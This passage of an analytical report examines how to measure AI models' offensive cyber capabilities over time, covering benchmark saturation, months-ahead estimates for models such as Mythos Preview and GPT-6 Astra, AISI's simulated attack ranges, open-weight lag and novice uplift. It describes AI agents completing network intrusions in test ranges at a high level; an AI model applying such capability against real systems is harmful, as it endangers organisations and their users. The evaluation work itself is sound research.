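The method of combining benchmarks could matter more. Suppose a model has leads of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 months on five older benchmarks, which gives a median of 1. Adding three exploit benchmarks with leads of 8 months raises the median only to 2, but the mean to 3.6. An index that gives most weight to the harder tests could show an even larger lead. pointestimate's method might therefore find only a small lead even with the April version and the new benchmarks.

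### The best case for each reading

pointestimate's reading is strongest as an answer to the more dramatic claims about Mythos Preview. The post quotes a description of the model as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". No benchmark result supported that, and the model was the first to complete The Last Ones partly because earlier models had come so close. Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of its 32 steps in its best attempt. A median is also a sensible choice when developers publish some of the scores themselves, because one flattering result can't move it far.

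The post used only public figures, warned that its assumptions might not hold, and said that lack of time had limited its rigour. Its estimate was a reasonable summary of the scores available in early May, but most of those scores were for a weaker model than the one Anthropic had given to its partners.

Epoch AI had the right version of the model and tests that the model could still fail. Several testers measured the large gains, including AISI and the university groups behind ExploitBench and ExploitGym. According to Anthropic, security researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contributed to ExploitGym, so it would be hard to dismiss that benchmark as one company's showcase. The ExploitBench data probably puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, because for the other models Epoch AI took the better result from runs with and without prompts to keep going, but for Mythos Preview it had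 only the averages on the benchmark's website.

A seven-month lead is also less sensitive to the release date than a shorter one. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June. If Mythos Preview had come out on that date with the same scores, Epoch AI's estimate would fall to about five months, while pointestimate's would become a lag of more than one month. The seven-month estimate is still imprecise, with an interval of 3 to 13 months that covers anything from a modest lead to more than a year of ordinary progress. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that Epoch AI chose an unrepresentative set of tests.

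### Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

pointestimate doesn't appear to have updated the analysis since the April version's results came out. Epoch AI extended its index in July. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps over the earlier trend, and says they seem like a break in it. It gives no new figure in months for either.

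Mythos 5 seems to have been a smaller step. Anthropic described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. Epoch AI cites scores on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whole attacks, and confirmed with Irregular that results from different developers are comparable. Irregular has since published results for two OpenAI models:

| Model | CyScenarioBench |
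|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

We can't use these scores to measure Mythos Preview's lead in months, because the older models in Epoch AI's data scored zero. But it was well ahead of Opus 4.8, which the same company released later, with about twice the odds of success. GPT-6 Astra then improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by more, with nearly four times the odds.

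The results also bear on whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a faster trend, which AISI left open in May. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April, then on the old trend, a model of similar ability would have arrived in about November. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench by July. One company's unusual model can't explain that, since GPT-5.6 Sol came from a competitor. A faster trend across the leading developers fits better, although two or three models are too few to estimate its slope.

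GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, which supports the same conclusion. AISI describes the results as a rapid advance since April. Constantin quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, saying that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". But the published results cover only OpenAI models, so they can't show where Mythos Preview would have placed. Neither Epoch AI nor pointestimate seems to have published a cyber estimate expressed in months for Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

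### The answer depends on the skill

For exploit development, the later evidence favours Epoch AI. The April version was very probably ahead of the trend before it, and its lead was more likely several months than a few weeks. This conclusion is fairly firm because it holds across different tests and testers. Faster progress since April wouldn't change it, because the comparison is with progress before the model's release. The exact figure of seven months is much less certain.

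Mythos Preview was probably also ahead of trend on whole attacks against simulated networks, but there is less evidence for this. The April version was the first model to complete both of AISI's original ranges. There are too few ranges and comparable older runs to estimate reliably how many months ahead it was.

pointestimate's reading holds up better for reproducing known weaknesses, where CyberGym puts the April version on trend or at most a couple of months ahead. Capture-the-flag tasks are less clear. The percentage scores suggest a lead of about two months, while AISI's time horizons on its narrow tasks suggest a larger one. For defence, the only evidence is the early version's ordinary score on CTI-REALM.

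It is still unclear whether Mythos Preview was ahead at finding unknown weaknesses. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that pointestimate's benchmarks didn't test this skill, which was central to Anthropic's claim. The essay's best evidence comes from XBOW, which found that Mythos Preview did substantially better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites by reading only their code. XBOW also noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper. Outsiders can't check the details of XBOW's test.

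Two experiments with older models had seemingly conflicting results, evidently because recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole file. The security company AISLE showed eight models the relevant code for two weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found, along with hints. All eight recognised one weakness, but only one fully identified the other. Semgrep, another security company, gave models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the whole files without hints, and none found either weakness.

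Both experiments used weaknesses that Mythos Preview was already known to have found, which favours that model. Weaknesses that GPT-5.5 had found and Mythos Preview had missed might have produced the opposite ranking. AISLE also sells a tool for finding weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in showing that cheaper models are good enough.

Anthropic has a private test that comes closer to a fair comparison, because models have to find weaknesses in open-source programs and then exploit them. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 61.5% and Mythos 5 in 80%. Mythos Preview clearly did better than Opus 4.8, but the test doesn't separate finding weaknesses from exploiting them, and without scores from earlier models we can't compare the result with a trend. Settling the question would require giving old and new models the same budget to search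 a set of programs whose weaknesses were selected without any model's help.

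## When a benchmark runs out of room

Some of the tests in the Mythos Preview dispute could hardly have shown a large lead, because the best models were already solving almost everything on them. Tests now reach this point quickly. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, said the firm's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater has a commercial interest in saying so, but the published scores also suggest that models are quickly outgrowing the tests.

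### How saturation appears in the scores

Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench. The logit line fitted to the benchmark's earlier records predicts 91% for April 2026, so the score was only nine points above the trend. If the model made one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, its true success rate could be as low as 93%, which the line reaches about a month later. The result is therefore consistent with the model being one month ahead of the trend or several years ahead. Stronger models can only tie this score, so it is the last record the benchmark can show.

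Gaps between models' scores also shrink near the top of a benchmark's scale. Irregular ran two OpenAI models on tests of very different difficulty. The first three rows below are sets of single-skill tasks, with scores from Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The last two rows are harder tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | 6 |
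| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% | 15 |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 23 |

On the two harder tests, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were 3.5 to 4 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The same increase in odds would raise a score of 94% to about 98%, so the six-point gap on network attacks may reflect as large an advance as the 32-point gap on CyScenarioBench. The gap on evasion is also small, but both models failed about half the time, which left plenty of room for a better score. The newer model had therefore probably improved very little at evasion.

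On a chart of time horizons, saturation lengthens the error bars. AISI calculated its error bars by resampling tasks and attempts 1,000 times. The upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were very long because both models had solved nearly all of AISI's six longest tasks.

A model's horizon is hard to estimate from a perfect record on six tasks. The next table assumes that each task takes ten hours, that a model either always or never solves a given task, and that success falls with task length at the rate used earlier for a model with a two-hour horizon.

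| True 80% horizon | Chance of solving one ten-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 100 hours | 97% | 82% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.5% | 97% |

Going from a 100-hour horizon to a 1,000-hour one takes more than three doublings, or nearly 16 months if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. A model with either horizon would probably solve all six tasks, and a model that solves all six could even have a horizon of only 10 hours.

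When models score near a benchmark's limit, one or two tasks can decide their ranking. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's long tasks only because GPT-5.5 didn't always solve one of them within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did better on AISI's expert-level tasks, where Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. These percentages would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each, in which case GPT-5.5 leads by three successes in 105 attempts.

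GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on the expert tasks, so scores there could still rise. Scores on AISI's basic tasks could not, because every current frontier model had fully solved them since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder. Averaging the two sets would have made progress on the expert tasks look smaller than it was.

An analyst can check for this problem by counting the tasks on which strong models get different results. If every strong model solves the same 95 tasks out of 100, only the other five can be used to rank them, so the ranking is less precise than the benchmark's size suggests.

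### Making an old test harder

The easiest way to give a benchmark more room is to tighten its token budget. A token cap keeps AISI's time horizons measurable, for example. But under a tight cap, the score partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates progress on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks into reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it uses to do so. Newer models improved in all three ways, and the gains in reach and reliability were concentrated on the harder tasks. Under a low token cap, a model that has only become more efficient can look as if it has learned to solve harder tasks. The study also found that all ten models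 it compared on these tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not reveal their full ability.

A stricter definition of success can also give models more room to improve, as when the ExploitGym judge rejected exploits that used the wrong weakness. On a cyber range, the evaluator could count only attacks that set off no alarm. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open collection of ranges, reports that models left warning signals when they faced defences, so this rule would probably lower their scores. It would also change the skill being measured from getting in to getting in unnoticed. Older results would be comparable only if the evaluator had recorded the alarms at the time.

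Evaluators can also require consistency by counting a task as solved only if the model succeeds on all k attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Models with success rates of 95% and 99% score similarly on single attempts, but they would succeed ten times in a row about 60% and 90% of the time, respectively.

The wider gap comes with wider uncertainty, because a small error in p becomes a large error in p^k. The extra attempts are what separate the models, and they cost more. Consistency is a useful measure where results still vary from run to run, as they did considerably in *AgentCyberRange*. It doesn't help once a model succeeds every time, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's six long tasks.

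### Linking a new test to the old one

When a test can no longer be extended, evaluators need new tasks. A quick way to get them is to update an existing benchmark with recent material. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with weaknesses from the previous three months. The new weaknesses may be harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. Such a benchmark also needs regular updates, and some editions may be harder than others, so their scores aren't automatically comparable over time.

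noze gives GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitGym as 42.4%. That leaves less room than it seems to, because faulty or unexploitable tasks may hold the ceiling to about 65%.

To continue an old series on a new test, an evaluator has to run some of the same models on both. Suppose an old benchmark of 40 tasks follows the trend from the earlier made-up example, which reaches 80% in month 12 and rises 0.231 a month on the logit scale. Three models have these scores:

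| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 32 of 40 (80%) | 10% |
| Q | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 30% |
| R, released in month 18 | no score | 60% |

P and Q are 1.13 apart on the old test's logit scale and 1.35 apart on the new one, so one unit on the new scale equals 0.83 units on the old one. R is 2.60 above P on the new scale, or 2.17 on the old one. The old trend takes 9.4 months to rise that far from 80%, so it reaches R's level in month 21.4. R is therefore 3.4 months ahead of the trend.

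The link is fragile because Q is near the top of the old test. R's lead would be 7.0 months if Q had solved one more of the 40 old tasks, and 0.8 months if Q had solved one fewer. To link the tests well, the evaluator has to run several models with middling scores on both before the old test saturates. After that, the only models with middling scores on the old test are ones that score close to zero on the new one.

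### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's cyber ranges went from far too hard for any model to solved in about two years of model releases.

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o | 1.7 of 32 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, 16 with 100 million |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
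| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Completed in all 11 runs that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Completed in all 12 runs |

For most of that time, The Last Ones measured the trend well, because almost every new model got further than the last and none came near the end on average. By spring 2026 the benchmark was running out of room. The April version of Mythos Preview stopped gaining from extra tokens before it reached the 100 million limit, at a high average number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped gaining, but at a low average. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little left to gain.

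In July, AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on the same network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses their assessment and concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended network.

Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, stayed unsolved slightly longer. In AISI's study of models released up to February 2026, the most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and none completed more than three. The early version of Mythos Preview also failed, but AISI found that it had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems, so the result is little evidence either way about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that the April version had produced the first complete solutions.

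AISI built Zero Energy to last longer. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin, the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has no planted route, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

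The design of the range, like the disabled safeguards, limits what the result implies about real networks. The range had automated security controls, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them, so the test didn't measure whether a model could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so a model had fewer ways in but also less to search.

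A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would, so the result is better evidence of their skill at moving through a network than at breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

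These conditions probably don't explain why the Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since all three faced the same range. But AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Why a jump from none to all has no slope

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0% and both Astra models score 100%, so the best-fitting S-curve is a vertical step that could fall anywhere between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

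Adding half a success and half a failure to each result produces a slope, but the slope isn't meaningful because it depends on the number of runs. Suppose two models come out three months apart, and the first fails all 12 of its runs while the second succeeds in all 12. The adjusted logits rise by 2.1 a month. If each model had made 100 runs, again with the first failing all of them and the second succeeding in all of them, the adjusted logits would rise by 3.5 a month.

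The number of completed attacks can also jump without a sudden jump in ability. If an attack has 30 steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one, it will complete the attack about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 74% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry them, but in a long attack, a modest gain in reliability at each step still greatly raises the overall success rate.

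Counting steps solved this problem on The Last Ones. It is harder to do on Zero Energy, which has no planted route, because models can take different paths and there is no fixed list of steps to count. Zero Energy is therefore more realistic but less useful for measuring a trend. Thesis9 notes that AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. None of the three models had an intermediate score that could link the two ranges.

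Models that always succeed still differ in the time and cost of their solutions. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These figures could form a new series once more models solve the range, although faster servers or lower prices would also improve them. The widely reported time of 5 hours and 18 minutes was GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, so it doesn't belong in a series of medians.

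### One jump or a faster trend

Even on a test with plenty of room, we can't tell from one model far above the trend line what will happen next. The model may be an exception, after which records return to the old trend. It may be a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. Or progress may have sped up. The table shows how far ahead of the old trend later record-setting models would be in each case, if the first surprising model was seven months ahead.

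| Months after the first surprising model | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated exception | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off jump | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pace doubles | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The first model has the same lead in all three cases, so only later models can distinguish them. If each measured lead has a standard error of two months, the difference between two leads has a standard error of 2.8 months. It would then take about six months to distinguish a doubling of the pace from a one-off jump, and much longer to distinguish a smaller acceleration. If the pace rose by a sixth, roughly the difference between METR's newest doubling time for software tasks and the earlier one, the lead would grow by only two months a year.

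An analyst can test these possibilities by fitting three lines to the logits or the logarithms of the time horizons:

no change: y = a + b·t

one-off jump: y = a + b·t + c, with c added only from month t₀ onwards

faster trend: y = a + b·t + d·(t − t₀), with the last term added only from month t₀ onwards

Here t₀ is the month of the suspected change, c is the size of the jump and d is the increase in slope. The second and third lines will always fit the existing scores at least as well as the first, because each has an extra number to adjust. A fairer test is to fix all three lines and see which best predicts the scores of the next few models. The analyst should also choose t₀ before seeing those models, because searching for the best-fitting date often turns up a change in data that has none.

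AISI left out one model at a time for its earlier trend. Doing the same for the period after the change would have achieved little, because in May that period contained only two models, both released in April. Two models released in the same month can show that the level has risen, but they provide almost no information about the new slope.

Later models should also come from several developers, because successive models from one company are not independent evidence.

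### AISI's question since May

An isolated break, one of the two possibilities AISI left open in May, now looks very unlikely. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success are about 3.5 times those of Mythos Preview on both CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym, so the records have kept rising from the higher level.

Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend is harder. On ExploitGym, the odds rose about 12-fold from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which came out two months later. They then rose 3.5-fold from Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra, which came out no earlier than July. This looks more like a large jump in April followed by slower progress than like April's pace continuing. The later progress could still be faster than the old trend, but ExploitGym is too new to have an earlier trend for comparison. OpenAI may also have used a different budget or success rule from the benchmark's developers.

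The Zero Energy results fit either explanation. Even if models had kept improving at the old pace after April's jump, they could have gone from never solving the range to always solving it, because the outcome depends on a long chain of steps.

AISI's forecasting record is better evidence of a faster trend. According to Thesis9, the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. A one-off jump should have required one large revision, after which new forecasts would be too high about as often as too low. If misses in either direction were equally likely, five forecasts in a row would be too low about 3% of the time. Judging how strong this argument is would require knowing the actual number of revisions and the size of each miss.

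There is still little evidence from different developers. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other companies' models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 came two months after Mythos Preview and improved on its odds on CyScenarioBench by a factor of only about 1.4.

A faster trend is therefore somewhat more likely than a single jump, but nobody can yet estimate its slope. AISI could do so by adding tasks much longer than 12 hours to its narrow suite and testing leading models from before and after April on them, all with the same fixed token budget. For the estimate to work, several of those models would have to solve some of the new tasks and fail others.

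## What a trend result can be used for

Officials and companies have to act before there is a firm estimate of the new slope. They already use trend results to forecast scores, to estimate when open-weight models will match today's best closed ones, and to judge how much danger real organisations face. Each use can now be checked against what happened later.

### A forecast from February 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted Cybench scores up to early 2027 in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of record-setting models against their release dates. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers, so they reflect general quality rather than hacking skill. The researchers then fitted an S-curve from Elo rating to Cybench score, using all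 the models they had run on the benchmark, including those that hadn't set a record.

Almost every leading model has an Elo rating, but few had comparable Cybench scores. The Elo step also made predictions more accurate. When newer models' scores on six general benchmarks were predicted from older models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points with the step and 12.5 without it. Feeding a straight line into an S-curve gives an S-curve in time, so the result is still a logit-linear trend.

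Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts of the Cybench score for January 2026. The cautious forecast, 55%, used only results from their own simple scaffold, which stopped each attempt at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The other, 66%, also used the best published results from any scaffold. On the second forecast, scores would reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

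Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 82% of the tasks on single attempts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 93% for Opus 4.6. The score passed 90% ten months before the central forecast and two months before the start of the 95% interval.

The months-ahead formula also works on a forecast. The next table uses a logit line through the predictions of 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December. The line is approximate because the December date is the median of many bootstrap fits.

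| Model and date | Cybench score | When the forecast line reaches that score | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, October 2025, one attempt | 60% | November 2025 | about 1 |
| Sonnet 4.5, October 2025, ten attempts | 76.5% | April 2026 | about 7 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025, one attempt | 82% | July 2026 | 7 to 8 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, one attempt | 93% | February 2027 | about 12 |

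Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports the ten-attempt score. An analyst who checked the forecast in October 2025 could have called it nearly right or seven months too slow, depending on how many attempts counted. The set of tasks matters almost as much. Anthropic's system cards score Opus 4.5 at 82% on 39 of the 40 tasks, 79% on 37 and 89% on 35. The forecast line takes more than five months to rise from 79% to 89%.

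The forecast's interval is still unreliable, because a bootstrap can't allow for a change in how developers build models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because most of their data came from models that predated reasoning training. Yet their interval allowed for arrival up to 28 months after the central date and only eight months before it.

Extrapolation can also overestimate progress. The same method predicted a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, for January 2026, but the leading models reached only about 80%. Meserole apparently presented this forecast to Congress. On Cybench, a hacking test, the method's forecast was at least 16 points too low. One possible reason for the difference is that the method assumed a perfect solver could score 100% on both tests, although SWE-bench Verified has many faulty problems. Another is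 that developers had already put much more effort into scaffolds for SWE-bench than for Cybench, which left more easy gains on Cybench.

The backtests could not have revealed errors of this size, because some of them extrapolated only two months ahead, which is easier than extrapolating further. A logit line through two of Anthropic's single-attempt scores, 60% in October 2025 and 82% in November, predicts about 95% for early February, close to the actual 93%. That line was drawn in hindsight, and two points could easily have given a bad answer. But Anthropic also wrote that the 93% was expected given the trajectory of earlier scores, so people looking a few months ahead were not surprised by a result that fell outside a one-year forecast.

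A planner who had taken April 2026 as the earliest plausible date for a 90% score would have been wrong, because a model reached that score sooner. A long-range forecast needs a much wider margin on the early side than the scatter of old scores suggests, and it needs updating whenever a model sets a new record. One benchmark and three models from a single developer are too little evidence to establish how accurate such forecasts usually are.

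### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimating how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones takes less theory than forecasting does. The evaluator runs an open-weight model, finds the earlier closed model with about the same score, and subtracts the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's. The evaluator doesn't have to fit a curve, or estimate the benchmark's ceiling, because a faulty task affects both models. Both models do have to be run on the same test under the same conditions.

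An estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is only as precise as the spacing of closed-model releases. Suppose closed models scored 40% in January, 55% in May and 70% in September, and an open-weight model scores 60% in November. It has passed the May model but not the September one, so its lag is between two and six months. An evaluator who calls it "comparable" to the May model would report a lag of six months.

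AISI used this method in July 2026 to estimate that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
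| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it fell below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The last row doesn't fit the headline range. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before DeepSeek V4-Pro and wasn't one of the best hacking models even then, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must be longer than seven months. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls on them because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

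Lyptus Research estimates that GLM-5 lags by 5.7 months, which is within AISI's range even though the estimate comes from time horizons on other tasks. Clark quotes Lyptus's conclusion that leading offensive skills may reach open-weight models fairly quickly. The agreement between the two estimates makes a lag of roughly half a year plausible for early 2026. It is less certain that the gap has narrowed, because the old and new ranges overlap and the new one is based on two models.

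The next test was Kimi K3, from July 2026, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. Eight points on 41 tasks would be weak evidence by itself, but UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The leading American models were still far ahead, averaging 28.5 steps on The Last Ones and, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, 76.2% on ExploitBench. Their odds of earning a point on ExploitBench were nearly seven times Kimi K3's.

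Kimi K3's estimated lag depends on which milestone is matched. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the same token budget in February, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind. Kimi K3 also completed the whole range once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, which suggests a lag of three months. This second comparison understates the lag, because the early version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and the best closed models now succeed in six or seven.

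### Why the lag can grow after a jump

A lag found by matching describes how long ago closed models were at the open-weight model's level. It contains no information about the closed models released since then. Suppose closed models improve at a steady pace with open-weight models five months behind, and then one closed release leaps ahead by seven months' worth of progress. If both groups afterwards continue at the old pace, the measured lag changes like this:

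| Months after the jump | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag found by matching | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

The measured lag doesn't change for the first five months after the jump, because open-weight models are still catching up with earlier closed models. It then grows by a month every month until open-weight models reach the new level. In this example, an official who added five months to the date of the jump would expect open-weight models to gain the new abilities seven months before they do.

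GLM-5.2 came out about two months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it most closely matched models released before them. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump. They might do so quickly, because their developers can copy published methods or train on the outputs of stronger models, and because it's easier to pursue something known to be possible. A cautious plan for defenders would assume the short lag, while a forecast of the most likely date should allow for a longer one.

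The gap in ability can also widen while the lag stays constant. If time horizons double every eight months, a model five months behind the leader has a horizon about two thirds as long as the leader's. If they double every 4.7 months, a model with the same lag has a horizon less than half as long.

### More weaknesses found, by whom and at what cost

A high benchmark score is only indirect evidence of harm. The rise in recorded weaknesses seems a more direct measure because it concerns real software. By May 2026, Epoch AI's count of serious weaknesses at 21 organisations was about 3.6 times the 2025 level.

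The number of weaknesses found is the amount of searching multiplied by the number found per unit of searching. A 3.6-fold rise could come from 3.6 times as much searching with equally productive tools, or from twice as much searching with tools 1.8 times as productive. Only the tools' productivity is evidence about the model, and nobody has published how much the organisations spent each month, with or without Project Glasswing's usage credits.

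Reports from the programme's partners are inconclusive. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but the claim also covered OpenAI's models. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The lead maintainer of curl saw "no evidence" that the model found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had, although those tools may have left little to find. Epoch AI concludes that the practical advantage probably comes more from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

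Even a perfect count of discovered weaknesses would not measure how many attacks occur. A company that finds and repairs a weakness makes its users safer once they install the update. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks so far. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported more than a thousand repairs to the Linux kernel in one month, and still no corresponding rise in exploitation.

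Three weeks later, however, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The reports don't strictly conflict, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more weaknesses overall. But officials can take little comfort from a few quiet months, since victims have to notice and report an attack before anyone can count it.

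Those attacks also relied little on the skills in which Mythos Preview stood out. The attackers used known weaknesses, ready-made attack software, and cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. The NCSC said that the tools gave typical attackers more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but no new capability. A trend in the best model's exploit development would have been a poor guide to these attacks, and the price of routine attacks is probably a better one. AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models solved every time. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so real costs may differ.

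### What novices can do with an agent

Danger also depends on who can use a model's skills. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, gave AI agents the same capture-the-flag tasks that they had earlier given to people. The participants included novices and technical users, some with a background in security. They had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks.

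The researchers then used Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands by itself, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

This is a large change in eight months, but the newer models differed in two ways. They were stronger, and they acted on their own instead of advising a person. Sperisen and colleagues also did not test the agents with new novices. They infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same results, which is plausible because the agents needed little guidance. One model also used progress that a different model had already made on a target system. This could realistically happen to an organisation that cleans up badly after an attack, but in a test it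 makes the second model look faster and cheaper than it is, so evaluators need to reset the target between runs.

Opus 4.6 came out before the April jump, and Anthropic described its Cybench score as expected. The tasks became easy for an unskilled user through progress that followed the existing trend. An organisation that worried only about models ahead of the trend would have missed this.

### Networks that fight back

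Nobody was defending RAND's tasks or AISI's ranges, and even Zero Energy had only automated controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an NCSC observation from March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A model that solves an undefended range every time might therefore fail on a network where somebody responds to alarms, though the noise wouldn't hinder it on a network where nobody does.

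Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but acknowledge that such tests would cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. This would make a trend line harder to interpret, because if the defenders improve between two tests, or start using better AI, a new model could score lower than its predecessor despite being more capable. An evaluator could keep one fixed automated defence for the historical series and run separate tests with human defenders to see how a current model performs against current defences.

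### The NCSC's response

On 1 December 2026, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risks for all of them. The post followed the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

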